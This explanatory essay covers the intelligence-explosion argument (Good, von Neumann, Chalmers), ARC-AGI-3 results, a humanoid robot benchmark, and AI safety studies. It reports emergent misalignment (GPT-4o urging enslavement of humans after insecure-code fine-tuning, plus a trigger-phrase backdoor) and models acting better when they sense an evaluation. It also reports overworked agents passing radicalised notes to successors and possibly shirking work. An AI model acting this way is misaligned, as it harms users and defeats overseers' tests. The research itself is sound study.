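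A network could memorise the answers, but this soon becomes wasteful. There are 810,000 ways to choose one three-digit number and then another to add to it. A method for adding takes up far less of the network than a list of sums and also works for sums that were not in the training text. Training keeps changes that reduce errors, so it tends to favour such methods when the network can learn them. Some of these methods, such as keeping track of who did what in a long passage, are useful for many kinds of text.

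Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for arithmetic, but after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the test problems and found only 17. When the model was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating a sum rather than remembering one.

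With models like this, a user can switch from one job to another by typing a request, whereas a user in 1951 needed a programmer. In 1962, Good predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. He reasoned that translation requires a deep analysis of meaning. The two abilities did arrive at about the same time and in the same models, but engineers produced them by training the models on text, without analysing meaning first.

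None of this proves that a model can handle a task unlike anything in its training. Its training text covers so much of what people do that most jobs a user can think of are at least similar to something in it. A model could therefore seem very general only because it has thousands of separate skills. To check, researchers need tasks that are new to the model.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, released *ARC-AGI-3*, in which an AI system plays abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan its moves. The games use no language or outside knowledge. Human testers, also without instructions, solved all of them.

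ARC-AGI-3's scoring is strict. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human baseline for each game comes from the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. For each level, the test divides the baseline player's number of actions by the AI system's and squares the result, so a system that takes 40 actions where the person took 20 scores (20/40)² = 25%. A system gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person, and later levels count for more.

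A system that solved every level would score 62.7% if it used about 26% more actions than the baseline player on each one, so that score doesn't mean the system solved 62.7% of the games. Most people would also score below 100%, because the baseline player did better than most of the ten.

At the release, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize's revised April paper put the best score at 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores rose slowly at first, to 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In just over five months, the best systems went from almost complete failure to fairly efficient play.

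ARC Prize published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%, and the gap between the two caused an argument. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model each new state of the game and passes on its moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

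OpenAI had pressed this point in July, when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories and reported a score of 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that with the official 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold gain in its title, so the two figures may not come from the same games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a harness is not allowed if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the tester reports them along with the cost.

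An earlier experiment shows why the rule matters. With a harness handmade for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had supplied the skill, much as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives a sceptical reading of the 99.9% that seems too harsh. Letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no information about the games, and nobody makes human players forget their thoughts after every move. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the 99.9% is more relevant to whether one system can learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

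The way Astra played is further evidence that skills carry over. It wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Claude Opus 5 had turned some of the games into algebra. The games contain no algebra and no text, so the models were apparently using skills from other subjects.

A more serious doubt is how unfamiliar the games are. The format has been public since March, and a developer could train a model on many similar games without seeing the ones in the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but on one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse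 than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test could not show what data Anthropic had used.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That score is comparable with the 62.7% only if it came from the Standard harness. Either way, the test can now measure little further progress, and a new one would have to be unfamiliar in some other way.

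### Laundry and lizards

Controlling a body is one such test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a benchmark on 25 November in which nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong explains that each model writes code to move the robot, while separate software keeps it balanced. The model gets five practice runs at each of ten tasks and can save instructions for itself. It then faces scenes with a different layout and lighting.

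All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano and came first overall, with 71.0 out of 100. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. The robots consistently had trouble grasping objects. Whenever one put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

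Some of the difficulty may lie in the control software. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, a group called Robocurve let GPT-6 Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. It then stood three bottles upright in 10 out of 10 attempts, up from 5 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

These results do not fit the order of Good's stages, in which engineers would build the lizard first and reach Newton last. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet months later newer models were still struggling to pick up a sock. Gill's musical machine has also turned out to be easier to build than his surgeon. Good's broader idea, that one system could learn many things once it had the right general capacity, has held up much better than his guess about what would be hard.

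### When a narrow lesson changes behaviour elsewhere

A model's dispositions can also spread from one task to others. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short extra round of training on a small set of 6,000 examples, all about code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

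The researchers then asked the model open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence or fraud. GPT-4o gave no such answers before the fine-tuning. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5% of the time.

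Several controls helped to narrow down the cause:

- When the researchers trained GPT-4o on secure code instead, it gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.
- When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was the same.
- When the training examples had insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was in the prompt.

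The comparison with the security class is the most informative, because the class should have made no difference if bad code alone caused the change. The model seems to have learned something more like "this assistant harms the people it works for" and applied it to conversations unrelated to code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports had a similar effect to training them on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

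In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning, looking for a model that learned to write insecure code equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. They also compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and the change on the training prompts overlapped considerably with the change on unrelated questions. A broad change in behaviour may be easier for training to find than a narrow one.

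This misalignment spreads unevenly, however. Zhang and colleagues found that some questions brought out far more misalignment than others, and that they could partly predict which ones from the network's activity before any narrow training. It also seems reversible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

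## Machines that consider their own work and situation

The argument's third claim is that a machine can come to understand its own construction and situation. A model can pick up a hostile disposition from a few thousand examples of bad code without any such understanding. In a more vivid version of the claim, robots will reflect on their working conditions. That wording could mean three different things, and no early writer seems to have used it.

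A machine might know what its parts do and how engineers made them. It might know its situation, for example that a customer has given it a job or that someone is testing it. Or it might have preferences about that situation, so that it would choose other work, or none, if it could.

People can have any of these without the others. A clerk can know who employs him and hate the job without knowing how his brain works. A neuroscientist who wakes up in an unfamiliar hospital still understands brains, although she doesn't know where she is.

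To improve machines, a machine only needs to know how they are built. Suppose someone gives a system the code that trains language models like itself and asks it to make the training 10% cheaper. The system has to understand what each part of the code does and predict how a change would affect the finished model. It doesn't have to know or care whether it came from similar code, who owns the computers, or whether the request is a test. Human engineers already improve language models without being language models, so the job can't require recognising oneself in the design.

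A machine's preferences and its awareness of its situation affect whether it keeps doing the work people assign it. A machine that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. A machine that preferred other work would have a reason to neglect its assigned work. Having both traits is probably a bigger problem than having either alone, because a machine that neglected its work but couldn't tell when anyone was checking would be easy to catch.

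The separation is imperfect. An agent on a long engineering job has to know some facts about its situation, such as which tools it has and how much text it can process at once. But it can know these without knowing who it is working for or why.

### Why the robots rebel in *R.U.R.*

The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* are artificial workers of flesh and bone, which a factory mixes from paste in vats. The general manager, Domin, explains that the best worker is the cheapest, so the designer left out everything that did not contribute to work. A visitor, Helena Glory, meets Sulla, a robot typist who knows four languages. Sulla knows that she is a robot and that the factory made her. Domin offers to have her cut open to prove it. She knows that she would "cease to move", but she has no preference about it and does not object.

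Ten years later, a robot named Radius refuses to work. Helena had put him in charge of the library so that he could read everything. He tells her that people only give orders and talk, while robots can do everything. He says he wants no master, then that he wants to be master over people. He doesn't complain about hours, pay or pain.

The characters disagree about what has gone wrong. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, admits that he secretly altered some of the robots, chiefly their "irritability". Helena had asked him to give them souls, hoping they would understand people better. Gall believes that the altered robots became aware of their superiority. Busman, the business manager, replies that Gall altered only a few hundred, about one in every million, and blames the sheer number of robots. Governments had also armed the robots and used them as soldiers. But Radius, who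 leads the attack, is one of the altered robots, and a few hundred organisers might be enough if the rest follow orders.

In David Wyllie's translation of Čapek, the robots' first organisation is a union at Le Havre. The robots object to having masters, but apparently not to the work. Helena's Humanity League had wanted them to receive wages, but they never ask for any. Their manifesto orders them to kill all humans, spare the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work, because "Work must not be stopped". They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room for everything they have made.

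The robots in *R.U.R.* don't know how they are made. Helena has burned the instructions, and the machines in the factory now produce only shapeless lumps. Eight million robots have died within the year, and none will be left in twenty years. The survivors offer Alquist the earth in exchange for the formula, and Radius tells him to dissect live robots to find out how they work. The robots know their situation and have violent preferences about it, but they can't make one more robot, let alone a better one, so their rebellion doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

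The play is poor evidence about what real machines would do. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes Čapek's response to a public discussion of the play in London that included George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton. Čapek thought critics paid too much attention to the robots, and wrote that he was "much more interested in men". His robots talk like human revolutionaries. When Domin reads their manifesto, he asks who taught them these phrases, and Radius later defends the killing by telling Alquist to read history.

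### Minsky's joke and Good's missile

At Teddington in 1958, Marvin Minsky suggested that the first intelligent machines might refuse to admit that they were machines. Only the really intelligent ones, which would come much later, would realise that they were made of electronic components and worked on principles from the 1950s. The remark is known from a paraphrase in Time, whose reporter thought Minsky was "perhaps joking only slightly".

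The joke makes the serious point that a machine also has to learn its idea of itself, and can learn it badly even if it is clever about everything else. Minsky returned to this point in his 1965 essay "Matter, Mind and Models", where he expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn as people about the relation between mind and matter.

Language models don't quite follow the order he joked about. A model that has only learned to predict text can easily write as if it were a person, because people wrote most of the text. Developers then train it to describe itself as an AI. When it does so, it is correct, but the statement mostly reflects that training and is no sign of unusual intelligence. A machine that denied being a computer could still design a better computer if it understood how computers work.

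In his 1962 essay, Good hoped that properly motivated machines would make useful political and economic suggestions. He considered the objection that nobody can motivate a machine, because machines feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain.

A simple homing missile measures the angle between its heading and the direction of its target, then turns to reduce that angle. If the target swerves, the missile turns again. Anyone can predict this without deciding whether the missile feels anything. The missile is therefore a good answer to the objection as Good stated it, because it shows that a machine can pursue a goal without feelings. But it doesn't show that a machine would have preferences about its own job, since the missile has no representation of itself as a missile and nothing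 in its mechanism resists exploding.

Good qualified his suggestion that machines might really feel pain with "perhaps", and referred readers to another of his papers for the details. An engineer could want the function of pain without the feeling. In *R.U.R.*, Dr Gall is developing pain nerves because robots keep breaking their fingers in machinery without noticing. A signal that made a robot pull its hand away would prevent this damage whether or not the robot suffered. Turing's punishment signals were likewise supposed to change a machine's habits without requiring it to suffer.

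Good also noticed that a machine's preferences could hinder progress, since a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This works only if the machine counts the enlarged version as itself, which becomes less obvious as the changes add up. His example still supports the distinction between ability and willingness, because the selfish machine knows enough to design its successor but holds back because it also knows that the successor would replace it.

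### Agents with tedious work

In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether the work that language models do changes the political attitudes they express. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four that processed text, and that its job was to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tested in three separate runs.

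The researchers varied four conditions independently:

- **Work.** In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager sent adequate work back for five or six rounds of revision, with no explanation except that it still didn't fully meet the rubric.
- **Pay.** After the task, the model learned how many credits each worker received. The shares were equal, or they were unequal because of performance, a coin flip, or a bias towards a system that a human operated.
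- **Manager.** The manager was either respectful and collaborative or curt and hierarchical.
- **Stakes.** Half the models heard nothing about consequences. The rest heard that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

These make 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, the models answered a survey on the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, labour unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI, rating their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience.

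The work itself had the largest effect. After repeated rejections, models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and their responses changed most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more likely to agree that AI companies must treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not show these additional changes. The words "unionize" and "hierarchy" most distinguished the tweets and articles in the grinding condition from those in the light one.

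Pay and the manager's manner had no big effect, which surprised the researchers. This counts against the idea that the models were reacting to injustice, since lower pay because of a coin flip was about as clear an injustice as the experiment contained.

The changes were small in raw terms, about 2% to 5% of the scale. The paper also reports Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *d* was −0.6, which by convention is a medium to large effect. But a small spread makes a modest shift look large, and one model answering similar prompts will probably vary less than a group of people would. For example, if the average falls by 5% of the six-point span, or 0.3 of a point, and answers typically vary by half a point, then *d* is −0.3 ÷ 0.5 = −0.6. The paper argues that its estimates are conservative because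 a few rounds of pointless revision are a mild treatment. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that a harsher treatment has a larger effect.

In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers tested whether the changes could outlast a session by asking each model to write a two- or three-paragraph note for a future instance of itself that would work in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always discussed the working conditions. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro told its successor to remember "the feeling of having no voice", look for a means of recourse and, if there was none, simply carry out the task.

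New sessions then received these notes and did the light version of the work. On average, models given a note from a grinding session still expressed more radical attitudes. Agents commonly save notes like these to do better next time, and people may not read them closely.

Imas, Hall and Nguyen published the study in a newsletter, not a peer-reviewed journal, and they call the follow-up preliminary. In his own copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall discloses consulting income from three companies, including Meta, which develops its own AI models. The study measured only models' statements. The researchers suspect that an agent with these attitudes might shirk or sabotage its work, but they left testing this to later experiments.

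### Role-play or preference

A reader of the post objected in a comment that the models were acting out human writing about labour. People's class consciousness, the reader argued, depends on material interests, a body and the need to earn a living, and a language model has none of these. Its training text contains many stories of frustrated workers under bad managers, so when a session starts to resemble one, the model continues it. Radius had also read the library before he quoted history to Alquist, though a language model has read far more.

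The researchers largely agree. They describe the models as role-playing and suggest that grinding work leads a model to adopt the persona of a person who does such work. They say they are not claiming the models are conscious, but they argue that whether the models are only role-playing may not matter to an employer. If an agent decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants, a persona that affects its decisions has real consequences even if the model is not conscious.

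That reply is right about consequences, but the distinction between a role and a preference still matters for prediction. A role should disappear when the story changes, while a preference should also appear in settings unrelated to the story. The survey can't distinguish them because its political questions come right after a story about work.

A better experiment would give the models the same work without the workplace story. A software checker could reject the summary five times with the message "requirements not met", without mentioning workers, managers or credits. If the models' attitudes no longer shifted, the story was probably responsible for the earlier shift. Researchers could also measure behavior instead of opinions. After the revisions, they could let the model choose between more of the same work and a different task that earned fewer credits, or give it an unrelated spreadsheet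 and count the errors it missed. A model that gives up credits to avoid a kind of work, across several assigned characters and descriptions of the work, shows something closer to a preference than one that endorses unions in a survey.

Since the model's weights stay fixed, the change can last beyond a grinding session only through the notes. To find out what the notes carry, researchers could give new sessions notes written by an overworked model, by a model told to imitate an overworked employee, and by a person. If all three shifted the answers equally, the words alone would explain the effect. To look for a change in the model itself, researchers could fine-tune it on thousands of grinding sessions with every opinion removed, then test it on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment suggests that the effects of fine-tuning can spread to unrelated subjects, but it doesn't show that tedious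 work would cause this.

### Models that notice a test

Another weakness of the overwork study, which the researchers acknowledged, was that some of the models' writing showed they had noticed they were in a study. A summarising job followed by a survey of political opinions is easy to recognise as an experiment.

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured it with OpenAI in a study published in September 2025. They counted how often a model referred to being in an evaluation in the reasoning it writes before it acts. During one training run, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

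A tenfold rise in mentions may mean that the model recognised more tests, or that it became more likely to write down suspicions it would previously have left out. The measure can also miss tests that the model recognises but doesn't write about.

More worryingly, this awareness seems to affect behaviour. In the same work, the researchers reported evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed that someone was evaluating them. A good score on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. A model could learn to behave this way without resenting its work, if training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests.

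Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness. In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large set of questions about a model's own nature and circumstances. The best models at the time scored well below the human baselines at recognising their own outputs and the setting they were running in. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

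### What models can detect inside themselves

Introspection in a language model would mean finding out about its internal states from the states themselves, not only from text about language models. A model's statement that it is uncertain is weak evidence of introspection, because its training text contains many examples of people saying they are uncertain in similar circumstances.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments that partly avoid this problem, because he knew what state he had put into the network before he asked about it. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word or idea produced, added that pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the idea about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported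 a thought when he had injected none. In some cases it reported the injection before the idea had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words.

Another experiment tested whether a model could tell its own output from someone else's. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he also injected the idea of that word into the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model apparently checked the word against some record of what it had been about to write, and the made-up reasons show that its explanations are less reliable than that check.

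A success rate of 20% shows that some introspection occurs, but too unreliably to depend on. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this research alongside many other studies and notes that Lindsey's results were very sensitive to the prompt and to the part of the network he altered.

Studies disagree about whether models have any special access to their own states. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models and found them no better at predicting their own grammatical judgements than those of similar models. Both could be right, since a model might have access to some of its states and not to others. Song and colleagues also proposed a useful standard, that a system introspects only if it learns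 about its own states more reliably, or with less computation, than an outside observer could. Lindsey's detection experiment comes closer to meeting that standard than most, because the model had no behaviour to observe.

A machine that designs machines may not need to think much about its own work and situation. A model can learn how language models work from research papers and code, much as surgeons learn anatomy from books and other people's bodies.

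### Self-reference as a condition of self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues, of Beijing Normal University and Swarma Research, think that introspection matters much more than this. In a preprint, they conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can simulate its own operation. They call this ability introspection and distinguish it from self-awareness in the everyday sense.

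Their model is John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself. The machine carries a description of itself on a tape. One part builds whatever the tape describes, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in order and gives the new machine the copied tape. Because the machine uses the description both as instructions and as something to copy, it avoids the apparent need for a description that contains a description of itself, and so on forever.

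An English sentence can do something similar:

> Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the whole line again. They act on the part outside the quotation marks, which the part inside describes. Programmers call a program that prints its own code in this way a quine.

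Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, extends the trick. It guarantees that, for any computable rule *f* that turns the code of one program into the code of another, some program *e* behaves exactly as the program *f*(*e*) does. A program can therefore obtain its own complete code and do any calculation with it.

Zhang and colleagues chose a rule with three stages. The program simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and modifies the code to raise the score. The limit is necessary because simulating some programs would otherwise never end. The modified code can go through the same stages, which gives a sequence of programs S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on.

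The researchers proved something narrower than their conjecture. Within their formal model, a finite and self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must include a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. Having both does not guarantee that the program will improve. They also proved that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

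Today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", according to one review. It found that models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour weakly, detect their own errors unreliably and improve themselves only in shallow ways. A model also has far more weights than it could read at once, and the review found no evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights.

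The conjecture depends heavily on the word "self-contained". An agent at an AI company can read and change the training code in a file, train a small model and compare the scores, while the company supplies the computers and the tests. The training code is tiny compared with the billions of weights it produces, so a designer who understands the code can improve the next model without listing the current model's weights. Zhang and colleagues accept that a description need not list every weight, which weakens the case that today's models are missing something essential.

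Many self-improvement methods stop helping after a few rounds, which is cited as evidence for a threshold. But one of the studies cited, by Huang and colleagues (2024), found that models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A reliable way to check answers might help such a system more than a better description of itself would.

If the conjecture is right, improvement without human help requires unusually complete knowledge of construction. Even so, in the formal model, the program need not know who is running it or have any opinion of its work.

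## Machines that design better machines

A machine that understands how machines like itself work still has to turn that knowledge into a better design. In the 1940s this seemed impossible, because makers are usually more complicated than the things they make.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann examined this reason in his Illinois lectures of December 1949, where he pointed out that two seemingly obvious beliefs contradict each other. The first is that complexity should fall from maker to product, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must also contain a full description of the product and rules for assembling it. The second is that living things produce others like themselves, and over many generations their descendants have become far more complex.

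Von Neumann concluded that a machine below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he said that above this level the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He suggested counting simple parts, such as switches, girders and artificial muscles, as a crude measure of complexity, and guessed that the critical number was in the millions. ENIAC, the largest computer of the time, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

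John von Neumann designed a machine that copies itself by following a description on a tape. If M is the machine without its tape, and the tape describes M plus an extra device D, then M builds a machine that has both. The new machine has more parts than M, so the belief, drawn from factories, that machines can only make things simpler than themselves can't be true of all machines.

However, the description of D was on the tape from the start, and von Neumann accepted that a complete description is as complex as the thing it describes, so the extra complexity came from whoever wrote the tape. In nature nobody writes it, so random changes have to supply anything new. In von Neumann's model, a random change to the description of M usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, while a change to the description of D passes harmlessly to later generations. *From Idea to Reality*, a history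 of self-reproducing machines, explains that he wanted machines that could evolve this way towards harder and harder tasks. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, describes him as looking for a threshold above which machines reproduce without outside control and may become more complex.

A machine above von Neumann's threshold can build a better machine if it has a description of one, but nothing in its design helps it work out what that description should be. Lucky copying errors could improve the description, but this would be slow, as it was for life on Earth.

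### Good asks for a better design

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, proposed that machines could improve through engineering rather than copying errors. Once people had a machine that was "good enough", they could use it to design a better one. He did not specify how good the first machine had to be.

In his 1962 essay, Good proposed that engineers build and educate a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, then "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. People still do the teaching and asking in this plan. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with medicine and information retrieval making giant strides every month. In a note, he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

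In the 1962 essay, Good described only one round of design, leading to an explosion in science. A single much better machine could transform medicine, for example, without designing another machine. In 1965 he described the design step repeating, which would lead to the intelligence explosion he made famous.

### The argument of 1965

Good's famous version takes only a few lines. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

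1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one still, and so on.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

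The definition and the claim about design imply that the machine would be a better designer than any person. But thousands of people work together to design a modern computer, so a machine could be better than each of them and still worse than the whole group. Many copies of the machine could make up the difference if there were enough hardware to run them.

Being better at design than every person doesn't guarantee that a machine can match its own design, let alone improve on it. The argument also depends on people having designed the first machine. If that machine was the best they could design, and it can design better machines than they can, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than the machine that made it.

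That reasoning assumes that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer and that each machine represents the limit of its designer's skill. The second assumption doesn't fit neural networks very well. The developers of a language model write a training procedure and then test the model to find out what it can do. They could get a model that is better than they had reason to expect, and perhaps neither they nor the model would know how to improve on it.

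The biggest gap in the argument comes just before the conclusion, because a series of machines can keep getting better forever without getting very far. In a 2010 example from the philosopher David Chalmers, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together these gains never total more than about 21%, however many machines there are. If each machine were instead 10% better than the last, the total gain would be almost elevenfold after 25 machines and more than a hundredfold after 50.

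If a machine can design a better machine, that guarantees only one improvement. An explosion also requires each new machine to be capable enough that the next improvement is no harder for it to reach, even if that improvement is more difficult in itself. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom write that an AI that improves itself improves "the intelligence that does the improving". This explains how one gain could help produce the next, but not whether it would help enough to offset any added difficulty.

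Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't justify that certainty. He was more modest about how later machines would work, since their designers would all be ultraintelligent, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good also answered an economic objection. B. V. Bowden, who had edited *Faster Than Thought* (1953), an early British book on computers, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. Both that figure and the "small percentage increase" that would turn his baby into a Newton were guesses.

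### The premise that Chalmers added

Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity*, a paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as people, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. His timetable was much looser than Good's.

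The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend the method to get a child ten times as clever as Newton. Writing programs and training networks are probably extendible, because developers can use a better algorithm or a faster computer.

To argue for the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers added a premise that Good had left out. It says that every machine in the series will create another at least δ more intelligent than itself, where δ is the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. Because δ stays the same, the gains can't shrink to nothing. If the gap between a person and AI++ is 100 times δ, a series of about 100 machines will cross it.

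Even this premise doesn't make the growth fast. If each generation adds the same amount but takes twice as long as the one before, the hundredth machine will take too long to arrive to be useful. The growth is an "explosion" only if the time between generations also stays short.

Chalmers supported the premise with what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He allowed that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, as in his example of successive gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers.

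It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers replied that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It works for any ability that helps a system create others with more of that ability, as long as it correlates with things people care about. Skill at machine-learning research might be an example, since a system with a lot of it could build another with even more, and such systems would presumably be useful for much else.

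Chalmers argued against diminishing returns on the grounds that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in design. He compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But Turing's advantage over the average person is a poor measure of his effect on progress, because computers would probably have arrived at about the same time without him. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result about the limits of computation by another method in the same year, 1936, and the engineers who built ENIAC did not work from Turing's paper. The comparison also concerns one stage in the history of computing, so it is weak evidence about whether the hundredth improvement would be as easy for its designer as the first.

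### Thorstad on ideas that become harder to find

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenged this premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that people who predict an explosion rely on an unusually strong claim about sustained growth over a long period and have given too little evidence for it. One of his main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

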